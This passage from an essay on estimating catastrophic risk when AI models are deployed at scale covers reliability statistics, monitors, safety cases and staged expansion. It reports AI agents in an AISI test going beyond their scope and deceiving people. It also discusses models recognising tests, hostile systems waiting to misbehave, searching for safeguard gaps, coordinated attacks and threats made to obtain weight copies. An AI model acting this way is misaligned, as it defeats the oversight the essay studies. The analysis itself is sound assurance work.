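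The conditions were also far from those of ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. (Systems that behave differently under test raise a separate problem for any measured rate.)

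Multiplying 8.2% by a million copies to predict 82,000 incidents would therefore be wrong. But the result is strong evidence that these acts were not extremely rare under the test conditions. It can also be one factor in a longer calculation. If one real task in 10,000 resembled the test and the usual safeguards failed to stop 1 in 100 of the resulting acts, about 8 acts per 100 million tasks would get past the safeguards. In the running example, a million copies carry out 10 billion tasks a year, so the total would be about 820 acts a year. The 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 figures are guesses that an assessor would need to replace with measurements from real use.

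AISI had no monitor designed to watch that evaluation as it ran, and discovered the unsanctioned activity, which took place between 25 and 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the 28th. Its staff then stopped every run within an hour, searched all the transcripts and began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour they might have missed. Until an evaluator completes such audits, its earlier record of no incidents means only that it detected none.

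## Adding proofs, design arguments and safety cases

If a million copies ran for a year without a failure, an assessor could bound the failure rate at 3 in a million per copy. The running example requires 1 in 100 million. Aircraft software engineers have long faced a much larger gap. Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000, while the most dangerous aircraft failures are allowed to occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers fill the gap with evidence about how they designed and checked the software.

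Rushby is not satisfied with how DO-178B, a set of guidelines for aircraft software, connects its objectives for developers to failure rates. It lists 57 objectives at Level C, 65 at Level B and 66 at Level A, and these levels correspond to failure rates of roughly 10^-5, 10^-7 and 10^-9 per hour, respectively. He asks why eight more objectives should make software a hundred times more reliable, and why one further kind of test should do so again. The objectives concern whether the software correctly implements its requirements, and it is unclear how meeting them translates into a failure rate.

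### The chance that a design has no flaw

Bev Littlewood, a reliability researcher at City University in London, suggested that careful design and checking give some support to a different claim, that the software is perfect. Perfect software will never fail, however much people use it. This is stronger than correctness, because software can meet its requirements exactly and still fail if the requirements were wrong. For AI, the claim can be limited to one specified kind of failure, such as catastrophe, so a model that writes wrong dates could still be perfect in that respect.

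Perfect software contributes nothing to the chance of failure, so

P(fails) = P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect) ≤ P(imperfect).

Rushby applies this to a single use of the software, but the reasoning holds for any number of copies and uses, since no copy of a perfect design can fail. In the running example, an assessor who is justifiably 99% confident that the model has no shared flaw capable of causing a catastrophe would meet the target of 1 in 100, even with a billion copies. The stricter target of 1 in 100,000 would require 99.999% confidence.

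The 99% covers only flaws in the design. Damaged hardware or an operator who alters the weights could still cause a catastrophe. If the assessor reserves half of the allowed 1% risk for such causes, she needs 99.5% confidence in the design. Each new design also adds risk. If a developer released ten models, each with an independent 1% chance of a catastrophic flaw, the chance that at least one had such a flaw would be about 9.6%.

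On the other hand, the bound assumes that an imperfect design is certain to fail, which is often too pessimistic. A good record then counts for more than it does in testing alone. Suppose the assessor starts out only 90% sure that the design is perfect and knows nothing about how often an imperfect one would fail. A very unsafe design would probably fail in its first year, while a nearly perfect one would probably survive the next year. The table gives the chance of at least one failure in the coming year, using whichever failure rate makes that chance highest.

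| Failure-free years so far | Highest chance of a failure next year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 3.5 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.4% |

Testing alone would take about 300 failure-free years to support a 1% bound with 95% confidence. The calculation treats each year as one trial, so it also works for flaws that make every copy fail at once. It assumes that the years are alike and independent given the failure rate, and that the initial 90% was justified.

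### Where such confidence could come from

Rushby suggests interpreting the probability of perfection as the share of perfect systems among all the software that comparable teams might have written for the same job using the same methods. If assessors could inspect a random sample of such systems, the rule of three implies that they would need about 300 flawless ones to show with 95% confidence that no more than 1 in 100 is flawed. But AI developers change their methods from one model to the next, and no amount of safe operation shows that a model is flawless.

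A trained network is easiest to justify as safe when it is very limited. If it cannot carry out the steps of a catastrophe even when someone tries to make it, its aims matter much less. This argument weakens as models become more capable.

Rushby expects engineers to claim perfection mainly for small, simple programs that monitor or back up a larger system. Aircraft often use a complex program to perform a task and a much simpler one to check for unsafe behaviour. An AI developer could similarly put a small program between each copy of the model and the network to block transfers of weights to any computer not on the authorised list. The assessor would then need high confidence in a short program that people can read, and much less in the model.

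Rushby reports a result, from joint work with Littlewood, that makes this arrangement attractive. The chance that both the main program and the monitor fail on a given use is at most the chance that the main program fails multiplied by the chance that the monitor is imperfect. If each is 1 in 10,000, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in 100 million. This multiplication is valid because whether the monitor is perfect does not depend on the input. Multiplying the two programs' failure rates could understate the risk, because both may fail on the same hard inputs.

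For a large population, the monitor's 1 in 10,000 figure matters more than the product of 1 in 100 million per task. Suppose the million copies carry out 10 billion tasks in a year, and the model attempts a forbidden transfer in 1 in 10,000 of them. The product gives an average of 100 successful transfers. But these would all come from the same flaw in the monitor, and the chance that the flaw exists is at most 1 in 10,000. If it does, up to a million transfers could succeed; otherwise none would. The risk that any forbidden transfer succeeds across the population is therefore at most 1 in 10,000.

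These figures assume that an imperfect monitor fails whenever it is needed. This is pessimistic for ordinary software, whose flaws may show up only on rare inputs, but it is reasonable when a hostile model is searching for flaws to exploit.

An assessor may also doubt both programs for the same reason, such as a misunderstanding of what the system is supposed to do. Rushby suggests giving that possibility its own probability. If it is 1 in 1,000, it far outweighs the 1 in 100 million. A monitor can also stop only what it can detect. A short program can check a network address, but it cannot determine whether a model's advice to a government is honest.

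### What can go wrong with a proof

A formal proof that the monitor meets its specification would raise confidence in it. Rushby treats the proof as evidence and asks how it might mislead. The table lists his hazards, with the rough probabilities he thinks an assessor could justify after careful work.

| Hazard | Rushby's suggested probability |
|---|---|
| The requirements or assumptions are wrong | None given, because he leaves it to the wider safety argument |
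| The formal specification contradicts itself, so anything can be proved from it | Removable by technical methods |
| The formal specification does not mean what its authors intended | About 1 in 10,000 |
| The proof leaves gaps, for example between a model of the program and the code that runs | About 1 in 10,000 |
| The proof tool accepts a false proof | 1 in 100,000 or less |

Non-specialists tend to worry most that the proof tool itself is unsound, but Rushby, who has worked on formal verification for many years, ranks this hazard lowest. Some proof tools rely on a very small core. HOL Light's core is about 400 lines long, and a stronger version of HOL Light has proved it sound. Rushby worries more about specifications. When researchers ran automated checks on specifications that had been written without them, including some from industry, they found flaws in most. Specification writers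 can look for such flaws by trying to prove statements that should follow from the specification, and by checking that statements that should be false have counterexamples.

Rushby also wants engineers to test verified software thoroughly, because tests can expose false assumptions behind the proof. He says a failure in a final test puts the assurance for the whole system in doubt.

His three figures add up to about 1 in 4,800, well within the 1 in 100 that the running example allows. But they are his own judgements, and he leaves open whether anyone could credibly claim a probability of imperfection as low as 1 in a million. They also leave out wrong requirements, which he says seem to be the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. The requirement is fairly easy to state for a program that checks network addresses, but stating it is the hardest part for friendliness. An assessor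 with a 5% doubt that the specification covers every route to catastrophe cannot reach 99% confidence by improving the proof.

### Bounds on the risk of each action

Some AI researchers want to build the calculation of risk into the system. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme called Guaranteed Safe AI. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system as having a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a safety specification that defines which states of the world are unacceptable, and a verifier that checks a proposed action or policy against the specification. The world model can be a set of competing theories with a probability for each, so the result may be a bound on risk, despite the programme's name. The bound holds only if the world model is good enough and the specification covers the harms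 that matter. Bengio and colleagues call it an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the programme.

Their own paper concerns the verifier. They want an upper limit on the chance of harm from each action an AI proposes, even though nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. Following the average opinion could be disastrous if the correct member is in the minority. It would be safe to follow the most worried member, but that member's theory may be far-fetched. They therefore follow the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

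It ranks the theories from most to least probable given the data so far. It then keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps. In this invented example, α is 0.5%.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the action causes harm | Kept? |
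|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 | Yes |
| B | 9% | 1% | Yes |
| C | 0.9% | 20% | Yes |
| D | 0.1% | 50% | No |

The average chance of harm across the four theories is 0.32%, but the bound is 20%. A system that rejected every action with a bound above 1% would reject this one.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's probability before any data arrived, the bound holds for every action at every time with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, if that starting probability were above 10%, the bound would hold with at least 95% probability. In practice, nobody knows the starting probability, and the proof fails if the true theory is not on the list.

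The confidence does not weaken as the system takes more actions, but the risks permitted for each action still add up. Suppose all million copies share one such safeguard, and it checks one action for each of their 10 billion tasks. If δ uses up half the target of 1 in 100, the safeguard must reject any action with a bound above 1 in 2 trillion, so the system might do very little.

The paper's experiment shows this trade-off in a simple game. An agent chooses among ten options up to 25 times, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward is too large. With a small α, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. Values in between did about as well as using the average chance of harm. The game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee would require an α below about 1 in 20,000. The experiment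 therefore supports the mathematics but gives little reason to think the safeguard would be both safe and useful.

It is also far from being applicable to a language model, for which Bengio and colleagues would need to approximate these probabilities with another neural network. They ask how to stop the AI from finding loopholes in that network. Another difficulty is that the theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" predict the same data until somebody tampers with the record. Their method can keep both theories, so a system might avoid the first act of tampering if the true theory counts it as harmful.

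He, Fan and colleagues want developers of robots and self-driving cars to prove a bound on the remaining risk of the whole system, which suits the kind of target in the running example better than a bound on one action. But any such proof needs a model of how often the system will meet each situation, so it has the same problem as unrepresentative tests. The demonstrations described so far are also small. Agarwal's partly certified network of 2026, for example, had 32 hidden units.

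### Combining the evidence in a safety case

No single proof or test covers every route to catastrophe, so a safety case combines several. Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer might make a safety case for advanced AI. The developer first defines the whole system, including the people and monitoring software around the models, and describes the setting in which it will run. It then lists unacceptable outcomes, such as model weights leaving the company's servers, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights. Finally, it divides the system into smaller parts and assesses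 what each could do alone and what they could do together.

For each part, developers can argue that the AI could not cause the outcome in any realistic setting (inability), that it could not do so given the safeguards (control), or that it could but would not (trustworthiness). They can also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that are at least as credible as human experts (deference). Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in order as AI becomes more capable. They rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness for very powerful AI, and none received full marks on all three.

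Clymer and colleagues call the compounding formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, naive for this purpose because developers can react to failed attempts. Suppose a developer will shut down every copy as soon as it catches one trying to cause a catastrophe. Catastrophe then requires an attempt to succeed before the developer catches one. If attempts are independent, the chance of this, once attempts begin, is at most

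P(succeeds) / (P(caught) + P(succeeds)).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 90% chance of being caught, the overall chance of a success is 1.1%, whether there are ten attempts or ten thousand. Without the shutdown, a thousand attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success. A control argument could therefore come close to the running example's target for any number of copies, even if every copy were hostile.

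This depends on the attempts happening one at a time. If a hundred copies acted at once, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. Clymer and colleagues warn of such coordinated attacks. They also warn that AI systems might threaten to disrupt hospitals or power grids unless developers help them copy their weights to outside computers. Copies might also learn from failed attempts that nobody noticed, so testers could give the AI some practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

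### Doubts that add up

A developer can assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities into an overall figure. Clymer and colleagues treat this step as optional and give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a deployment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to part of an argument that a model could not give meaningful help to cyberattackers. That part had only seven elements, but all of them had to be true, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each element.

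They used two methods, and both gave about 95% confidence in the whole argument. One multiplies the confidence in each element (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95), which assumes that the doubts are independent. The other adds up the doubts (7 × 0.7% = 4.9%), which gives an upper limit on the total doubt whether or not they are independent. Risk accumulates across copies in the same way that doubt accumulates across the longer arguments in the table.

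| Elements that must all be true | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall | Confidence needed in each for 99% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 99.86% |
| 30 | 99.83% | 99.97% |
| 100 | 99.95% | 99.99% |

Barrett and colleagues suspect that such figures would be very hard to reach, especially where an element depends on a forecast. The problem may be less severe if the elements tend to be wrong together. With 95% confidence in each of seven elements, overall confidence could be as low as 65% if no two were ever wrong at once, or as high as 95% if all seven were always wrong together.

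Separate arguments for the same conclusion can also help. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 1% chance that both are. But if two percentage points of each argument's doubt come from a shared assumption, the chance rises to about 2.7%. Shared assumptions quickly reduce the benefit of a second argument, just as shared mistakes reduce the benefit of having separate teams write the same program.

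Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the figures. They argue that this makes the estimates reproducible and could make the reasoning easier to inspect. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and different language models often make the same errors.

Confidence in an argument is different from the probability stated in its conclusion. Suppose the conclusion of a safety case is that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. An assessor is 95% confident in the case, and she thinks the yearly chance would be 1 in 10 if the case were wrong. Her overall estimate is then about 0.5% a year. Almost all of that comes from the 5% chance that the case is wrong, so making the stated risk ten times smaller would hardly change it.

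### OpenAI's proposal for frontier training

After the Hugging Face attack and later incidents, safety cases moved from research papers into company policy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power when new levels of capability bring new complexity.

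According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's proposal requires someone from another team to look for flaws in the safety case, estimate the risk independently and write a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security hole, could invalidate the case, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all the affected runs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the deployment of models inside or outside the company.

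thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would make a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. Clymer and colleagues' shutdown calculation supports him, because it works only if developers respond to failed attempts.

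By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI had also engaged four outside organisations to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish its conclusions, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. In thezvi's view, the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same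 access as employees.

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of these four claims. Adding the doubts gives up to a 20% chance that at least one is false. To meet the target of 1 in 100, she would also have to believe that the chance of catastrophe is at most 5% if at least one claim is false. Calculating the total shows that her decision depends on this 5% figure, which she could not have learned from the claims alone or from a verbal rating such as "low risk". If she cannot defend the figure, the argument does not support approval, even if each piece of evidence looks good.

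The total is much weaker as a reason to approve. If the assessor guessed 1% instead of 5%, her estimate would fall to 0.2% and the system would pass without any new evidence. The total also makes no allowance for routes to catastrophe that nobody listed. A dissenting report can add such a route, and the assessor can then ask the developer for evidence about it.

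## Judging whether past evidence covers a larger and more capable population

A body that approves a system based on its record is predicting that future use will go equally well. Even if the model and its users stay the same, a clean record supports a weaker prediction than many people expect.

### What a clean record predicts

Suppose n independent trials have produced no failures, and an assessor wants to know the chance that the next m will also produce none. She might start with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under that prior, the chance of n clean trials is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m clean trials is 1/(n + m + 1). After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is therefore

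(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

If m equals n, this is almost exactly one half. In the running example, a year without a catastrophic failure among a million copies would give only even odds of a second such year. If the population then grew to ten million, the chance of a failure-free year would be 9%. To be 99% sure of a failure-free year for a million copies, the assessor would need a record of 99 million failure-free copy-years.

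Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, state the result in hours instead of trials. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours without a failure. They admit that the prior behind this formula is unrealistic, so they also consider an observer with definite prior beliefs. In one example, the observer concludes after 1,000 failure-free hours that a system has even odds of running for a million hours without failing. The observer must start with a 45.8% belief that it will, so the test raises that belief by only about four percentage points.

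Littlewood and Strigini apply similar reasoning to development methods. If a method has succeeded in all n past projects, the chance that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a developer had produced ten safe models and the assessor had no other evidence, the chance that the eleventh was unsafe would still be 1 in 12. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software products.

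A larger population also encounters faults that a small trial would almost never reveal. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A million copies would run into each such fault about 200 times a year.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper about 20 years after writing it and found its basic message still valid. Cheaper computing had made much longer tests feasible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether testers could trust the equipment that ran the tests and judged the answers. They rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. They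 said they would emphasize confidence more in a new version.

### How belief in perfection improves the odds

The uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that a design is perfect. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) allows for that possibility and assumes the worst about how often an imperfect design would fail. The table shows how confident an assessor must be, before the record begins, that the design is perfect.

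| Planned use, as a multiple of the clean record | For 90% confidence of no failure | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1% | 7% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

The last column applies to the running example. An assessor who began 96% sure that the system was perfect could approve a second year of use for a million copies after one clean year. If she began only 86% sure, she would have to wait for five clean years. When the planned use is 100 times the past use on record, the record adds almost nothing to the case for approval.

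Like Rushby, Bishop and colleagues think such confidence is plausible for simple safety monitors, but not for self-driving cars on public roads. For complex systems, they suggest replacing perfection with confidence that the failure rate is below some very small value q. However, the predicted chance of surviving T further uses can then never exceed (1 − q)^T, no matter how long the clean record is. To predict a clean year for a million copies with 99% confidence, the assessor would need a q of about 1 in 100 million per copy-year or less. That is the limit she was trying to establish, so she would need evidence for it from outside the record.

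### Expanding a fleet in stages

Bishop and colleagues ask how much further a vehicle can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed level, instead of trying to certify it for its whole life. They call this amount of use the "confidence horizon". Each period without a mishap extends the horizon, which allows a larger fleet that gathers evidence faster.

In one example, a decision maker is 80% confident that a self-driving car meets a demanding bound on its accident rate, and wants 90% confidence of no mishap during early tests. The driving completed so far then supports that confidence for about three times as much future driving. One car runs for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third. By then the fleet has completed 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39, or 4.3 months for nine cars.

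A growing fleet uses up the horizon more quickly. If the horizon is five times the record, a fleet of constant size with one clean year behind it can run for another five years, but one that grows by the same number of vehicles every month can run for only about a year and a half more. In another example, five pilot vehicles run for two years, which would justify ten more years for the same five vehicles but only about ten months if ten new vehicles join every month. Adding three a month for the first year before moving to ten keeps the horizon from falling below about 15 months.

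AI use has grown faster than this, with ChatGPT's weekly users doubling about every ten months. If use has always doubled at that rate, the amount expected in the next ten months equals all the use so far. An assessor who can approve only as much future use as has already occurred could therefore approve only the next ten months of use. A longer clean record would not extend that period, because expected use would grow as fast as the evidence.

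### A procedure for adding copies

To turn these calculations into a rule for expansion, an assessor first limits the risk for the whole planned period, because a limit on each step alone would allow the total to grow. Suppose she is 98% sure that a model has no flaw capable of causing a catastrophe. If she requires 99% confidence that each step will pass without one, the method allows each step at least three times the exposure so far. A developer could then run 1,000 copies for a month, followed by 3,000, 12,000, 48,000, 192,000 and 768,000 in successive months. Each step would meet the 99% target, but the total chance of a catastrophe could be up to 2%. Smaller steps would not reduce that total, although fewer copies might be running when the catastrophe happened.

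The size of each step therefore needs a second limit, the number of copies whose simultaneous failure people could survive. This limit matters most when the copies share a flaw, because adding copies may provide no more evidence about that flaw.

Before each step, the developer should show a clean record with the tasks, tools and permissions that the new copies will have. The record must also go back far enough for slow failures to have been discovered. If investigators usually take three months to discover a failure, the most recent three months provide little evidence.

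Expansion also needs rules for stopping. In the method of Bishop and colleagues, a single mishap destroys all confidence in further operation. They note that assessors would ideally count potential accidents as mishaps, including violations of safety limits that happen to cause no harm. This is essential for AI, because a developer must stop before a catastrophe occurs. The rules below are one way to do that.

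| Event | What happens before the population can grow again |
|---|---|
| A serious failure, or an attempt at one that a safeguard stops | The developer suspends the copies that could repeat it, finds the cause and starts a new record |
| New weights, tools or permissions | The population returns to an earlier size unless the developer can show that the change does not reduce safety |
| An audit finds failures that the monitors missed | The assessor recalculates the record using the lower detection rate |
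| Users begin giving the model different tasks | The assessor counts only past use that resembles the new tasks |

Rules for stopping are necessary even after a careful approval, because an assessment made before operation can be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*.

### When a new version replaces the old one

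AI companies can release new versions within weeks of each other, and each new version starts with no record of its own. If a million copies of one version run for six weeks before a successor replaces them, they accumulate about 115,000 copy-years. If they did so without a failure, the uniform prior would give only a 10% chance that a million copies of the same version would run for a further year without one.

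Bishop and colleagues say that old evidence can still count if the developer convincingly shows that the changes did not reduce safety. Treating the old version's record as the new version's could then only underestimate the new version's safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a method for cases where it is uncertain whether a change reduced safety. The method combines the old record with partial beliefs about how the failure rates before and after the change are related, whether the change is to the vehicle or to its surroundings.

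Such methods produce limited gains. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that moves to a new setting and completes 200 scenarios there without a failure. With no earlier record, the assessor's conservative confidence is 84.4%. A thousand failure-free scenarios in the old setting raise it to about 89.9%, but further ones add little because they cannot remove the assessor's doubt that the old setting is a good guide to the new one. The example is a favourable case, since the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9% after the move. AI developers often make the opposite change, giving a more capable model harder work.

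Engineers in other fields build trust by changing one well-understood part at a time. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this works for complex software, because fixes can introduce new faults. They cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Retraining a neural network can alter behaviour that the developer never meant to change, so it is difficult to justify treating it as a small, well-understood change.

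### Systems that respond to their circumstances

All these predictions assume that future trials resemble past ones. That assumption can fail for a capable AI system even if its weights don't change, because its behaviour may depend on what it believes about its situation.

A more capable system may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model's rate of recognising tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. If testers had to discard a fifth of their trials for this reason, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise by only about a quarter. The greater danger is that the discarded trials would be the most important ones, because a staged opportunity to cause a disaster is probably easier to recognise as a test than a request to correct an invoice. A system may also mistake a real situation for a test.

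A system trying to get past a safeguard may search for its rare gaps. If a safeguard fails on one input in a billion, ordinary users would get past it about ten times in 10 billion tasks. A system that narrowed its search enough to find a gap 10,000 times as often would get past it once in 100,000 attempts. A more capable successor might succeed more often still, even if the failure rate on ordinary inputs stayed the same. In a larger population, more copies can search, and one that succeeds may tell the others. Testers can measure the safeguard against a determined searcher, but the result applies only to searchers of about the same ability.

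A hostile system that delays is harder to deal with. It may behave well until it expects to gain from misbehaving, which could depend on how many copies are running, what they can access and whether people could still stop them. A record of good behavior from a thousand copies would then be weak evidence about a million, because the thousand had nothing to gain by misbehaving. The failure rate could stay at zero until the last stage of an expansion and then jump.

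### What probability can still express

These objections undermine a failure rate measured on past inputs, but an assessor can still use probability to describe her uncertainty about which disposition training produced. Suppose she begins 90% sure that a model is safe, and assigns 8% to flaws that ordinary use would soon expose and 2% to a hostile disposition that stays hidden while the population is small. A long record without failures rules out the exposable flaws and raises her confidence to 90/92, or 97.8%. Further clean use by a small population can't raise it any higher, because the hidden disposition would produce the same record.

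Salako and Zhao derive the same kind of ceiling for nuclear protection software. As clean tests accumulate, confidence approaches roughly p/(p + q), where p is the prior probability that the software is perfect and q is the probability that the tests can reveal nothing. To pass the running example's target, the assessor would need other evidence to reduce the 2% to about 0.9%. She might examine how the developer trained the model, inspect its internal workings or test it in situations where misbehaviour appears advantageous. The 2% is a judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor would object that it has little basis, but leaving it out would be worse because that amounts to setting it at zero.

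Small steps are also a partial answer, because ordinary faults and impatient hostile systems are then likely to cause failures while people can still recover. A patient system could wait, but it would have to judge correctly when to act, and a copy that acted too early would expose the rest. Frequent replacement adds some pressure to act early, because a system that expects a successor within weeks may lose its chance by waiting. It might still wait if it thought its successor could share its aims. Developers can protect themselves more reliably by withholding the access that would let a system benefit from a failure, but this also limits how useful the system can be.

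### Whether safety measures make the eventual failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), three philosophers, argue in *AI Safety* that preventing early failures may be dangerous. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk would help her climb higher, so anyone who gave it to her would be making her fall worse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur, where a failure means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
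2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. First, an optimist may deny that failure is certain because safety could improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, that near-perfect control is much harder than causing damage, and that even a brief period in which danger outpaced safety could be disastrous. Second, others accept that failure is certain but hope to soften it. The response to them is that repairing damage is harder than causing it, and that softening measures may also delay the first failure. Third, those who take a longer view may think that people will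 learn from the first failure, or that the benefits of AI will outweigh it. Cappelen and colleagues answer the hope of learning with a climbing analogy, in which chalk that makes one climb worse makes every climb worse.

The first premise requires the yearly risk to stay above some minimum. Fallible people and devices may limit how safe each system can be, but the total risk can stay below 1% forever if the yearly risk falls quickly enough. People could also stop before a failure occurs. The argument is not defeated if failure is uncertain, however, because a small chance of losing everyone can be worse than a large chance of losing 10,000 people.

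Whether safety measures lower the chance of extinction depends partly on whether people give up AI after an early failure. Suppose there is an early stage at which a failure could kill 10,000 people and a later stage at which it could kill everyone. Suppose also that safety measures reduce the chance of an early failure from 50% to 10%. If people always gave up AI after an early failure, development would reach the later stage 50% of the time without the measures and 90% of the time with them. The measures would then have to cut the risk at the later stage by more than 44% to lower the chance of extinction. If people gave up after only one early failure in five, a cut of just over 8% would be enough.

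Cappelen and colleagues' answer about repeated climbs leaves open whether one failure changes what people do next. The only evidence so far comes from much smaller incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI changed its safety procedures and kept developing AI, which suggests people may not give up after an early failure.

The third premise does not hold for every safety measure. A commenter who skimmed the paper objects, on the LessWrong post *AI safety a climb to armageddon*, that many advocates mainly want a pause, which the climbing example represents poorly. A pause keeps the climber where she is. Cappelen and colleagues accept that handles fixed to the rock might both prevent a fall and slow one. A limit on the number of copies, or on what they can reach, similarly reduces the damage if prevention fails.

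Their argument applies much better to measures that remove small failures without changing the disposition behind them. Training that teaches a hostile system to avoid visible misbehaviour would give it a clean record, and a rule for staged expansion would then allow more copies. Cappelen and colleagues add that AI that seems safe attracts money, which speeds up development. An assessor can guard against a misleading record by counting the attempts that safeguards block and by refusing to treat a fall in visible failures as enough evidence to expand.

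### Two OpenAI release decisions

*Path to Astra* identifies GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, one of the capability thresholds in the company's safety policy. OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and, according to its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, planned to extend access to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

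OpenAI was more cautious about what the system was permitted to do than about how many people could use it. A few days of use by a limited group might have revealed common faults, but could not support a prediction for a far larger group. Even if the first group had seen no failures, the uniform prior would give only about a 1% chance of no failures if exposure then grew a hundredfold. The case for the wider release therefore had to depend on earlier tests and on the restrictions.

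On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This resembles the stopping rule for a new version, since OpenAI did not rely on the earlier model's record and acted on unauthorised behaviour before a public failure. Because OpenAI gave up a planned product, the decision is also better evidence of restraint than a written commitment would be.

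But OpenAI could act only because the model failed the tests. If a model with the same disposition had recognised the tests and passed them, it might have been released to the public on schedule. Shelving a public release also does not stop a company from running the model internally, and Christiano's takeover sequence begins with agents inside an AI company. An assessor would have to count internal copies in the population and apply the same limits to them from the first day they run.
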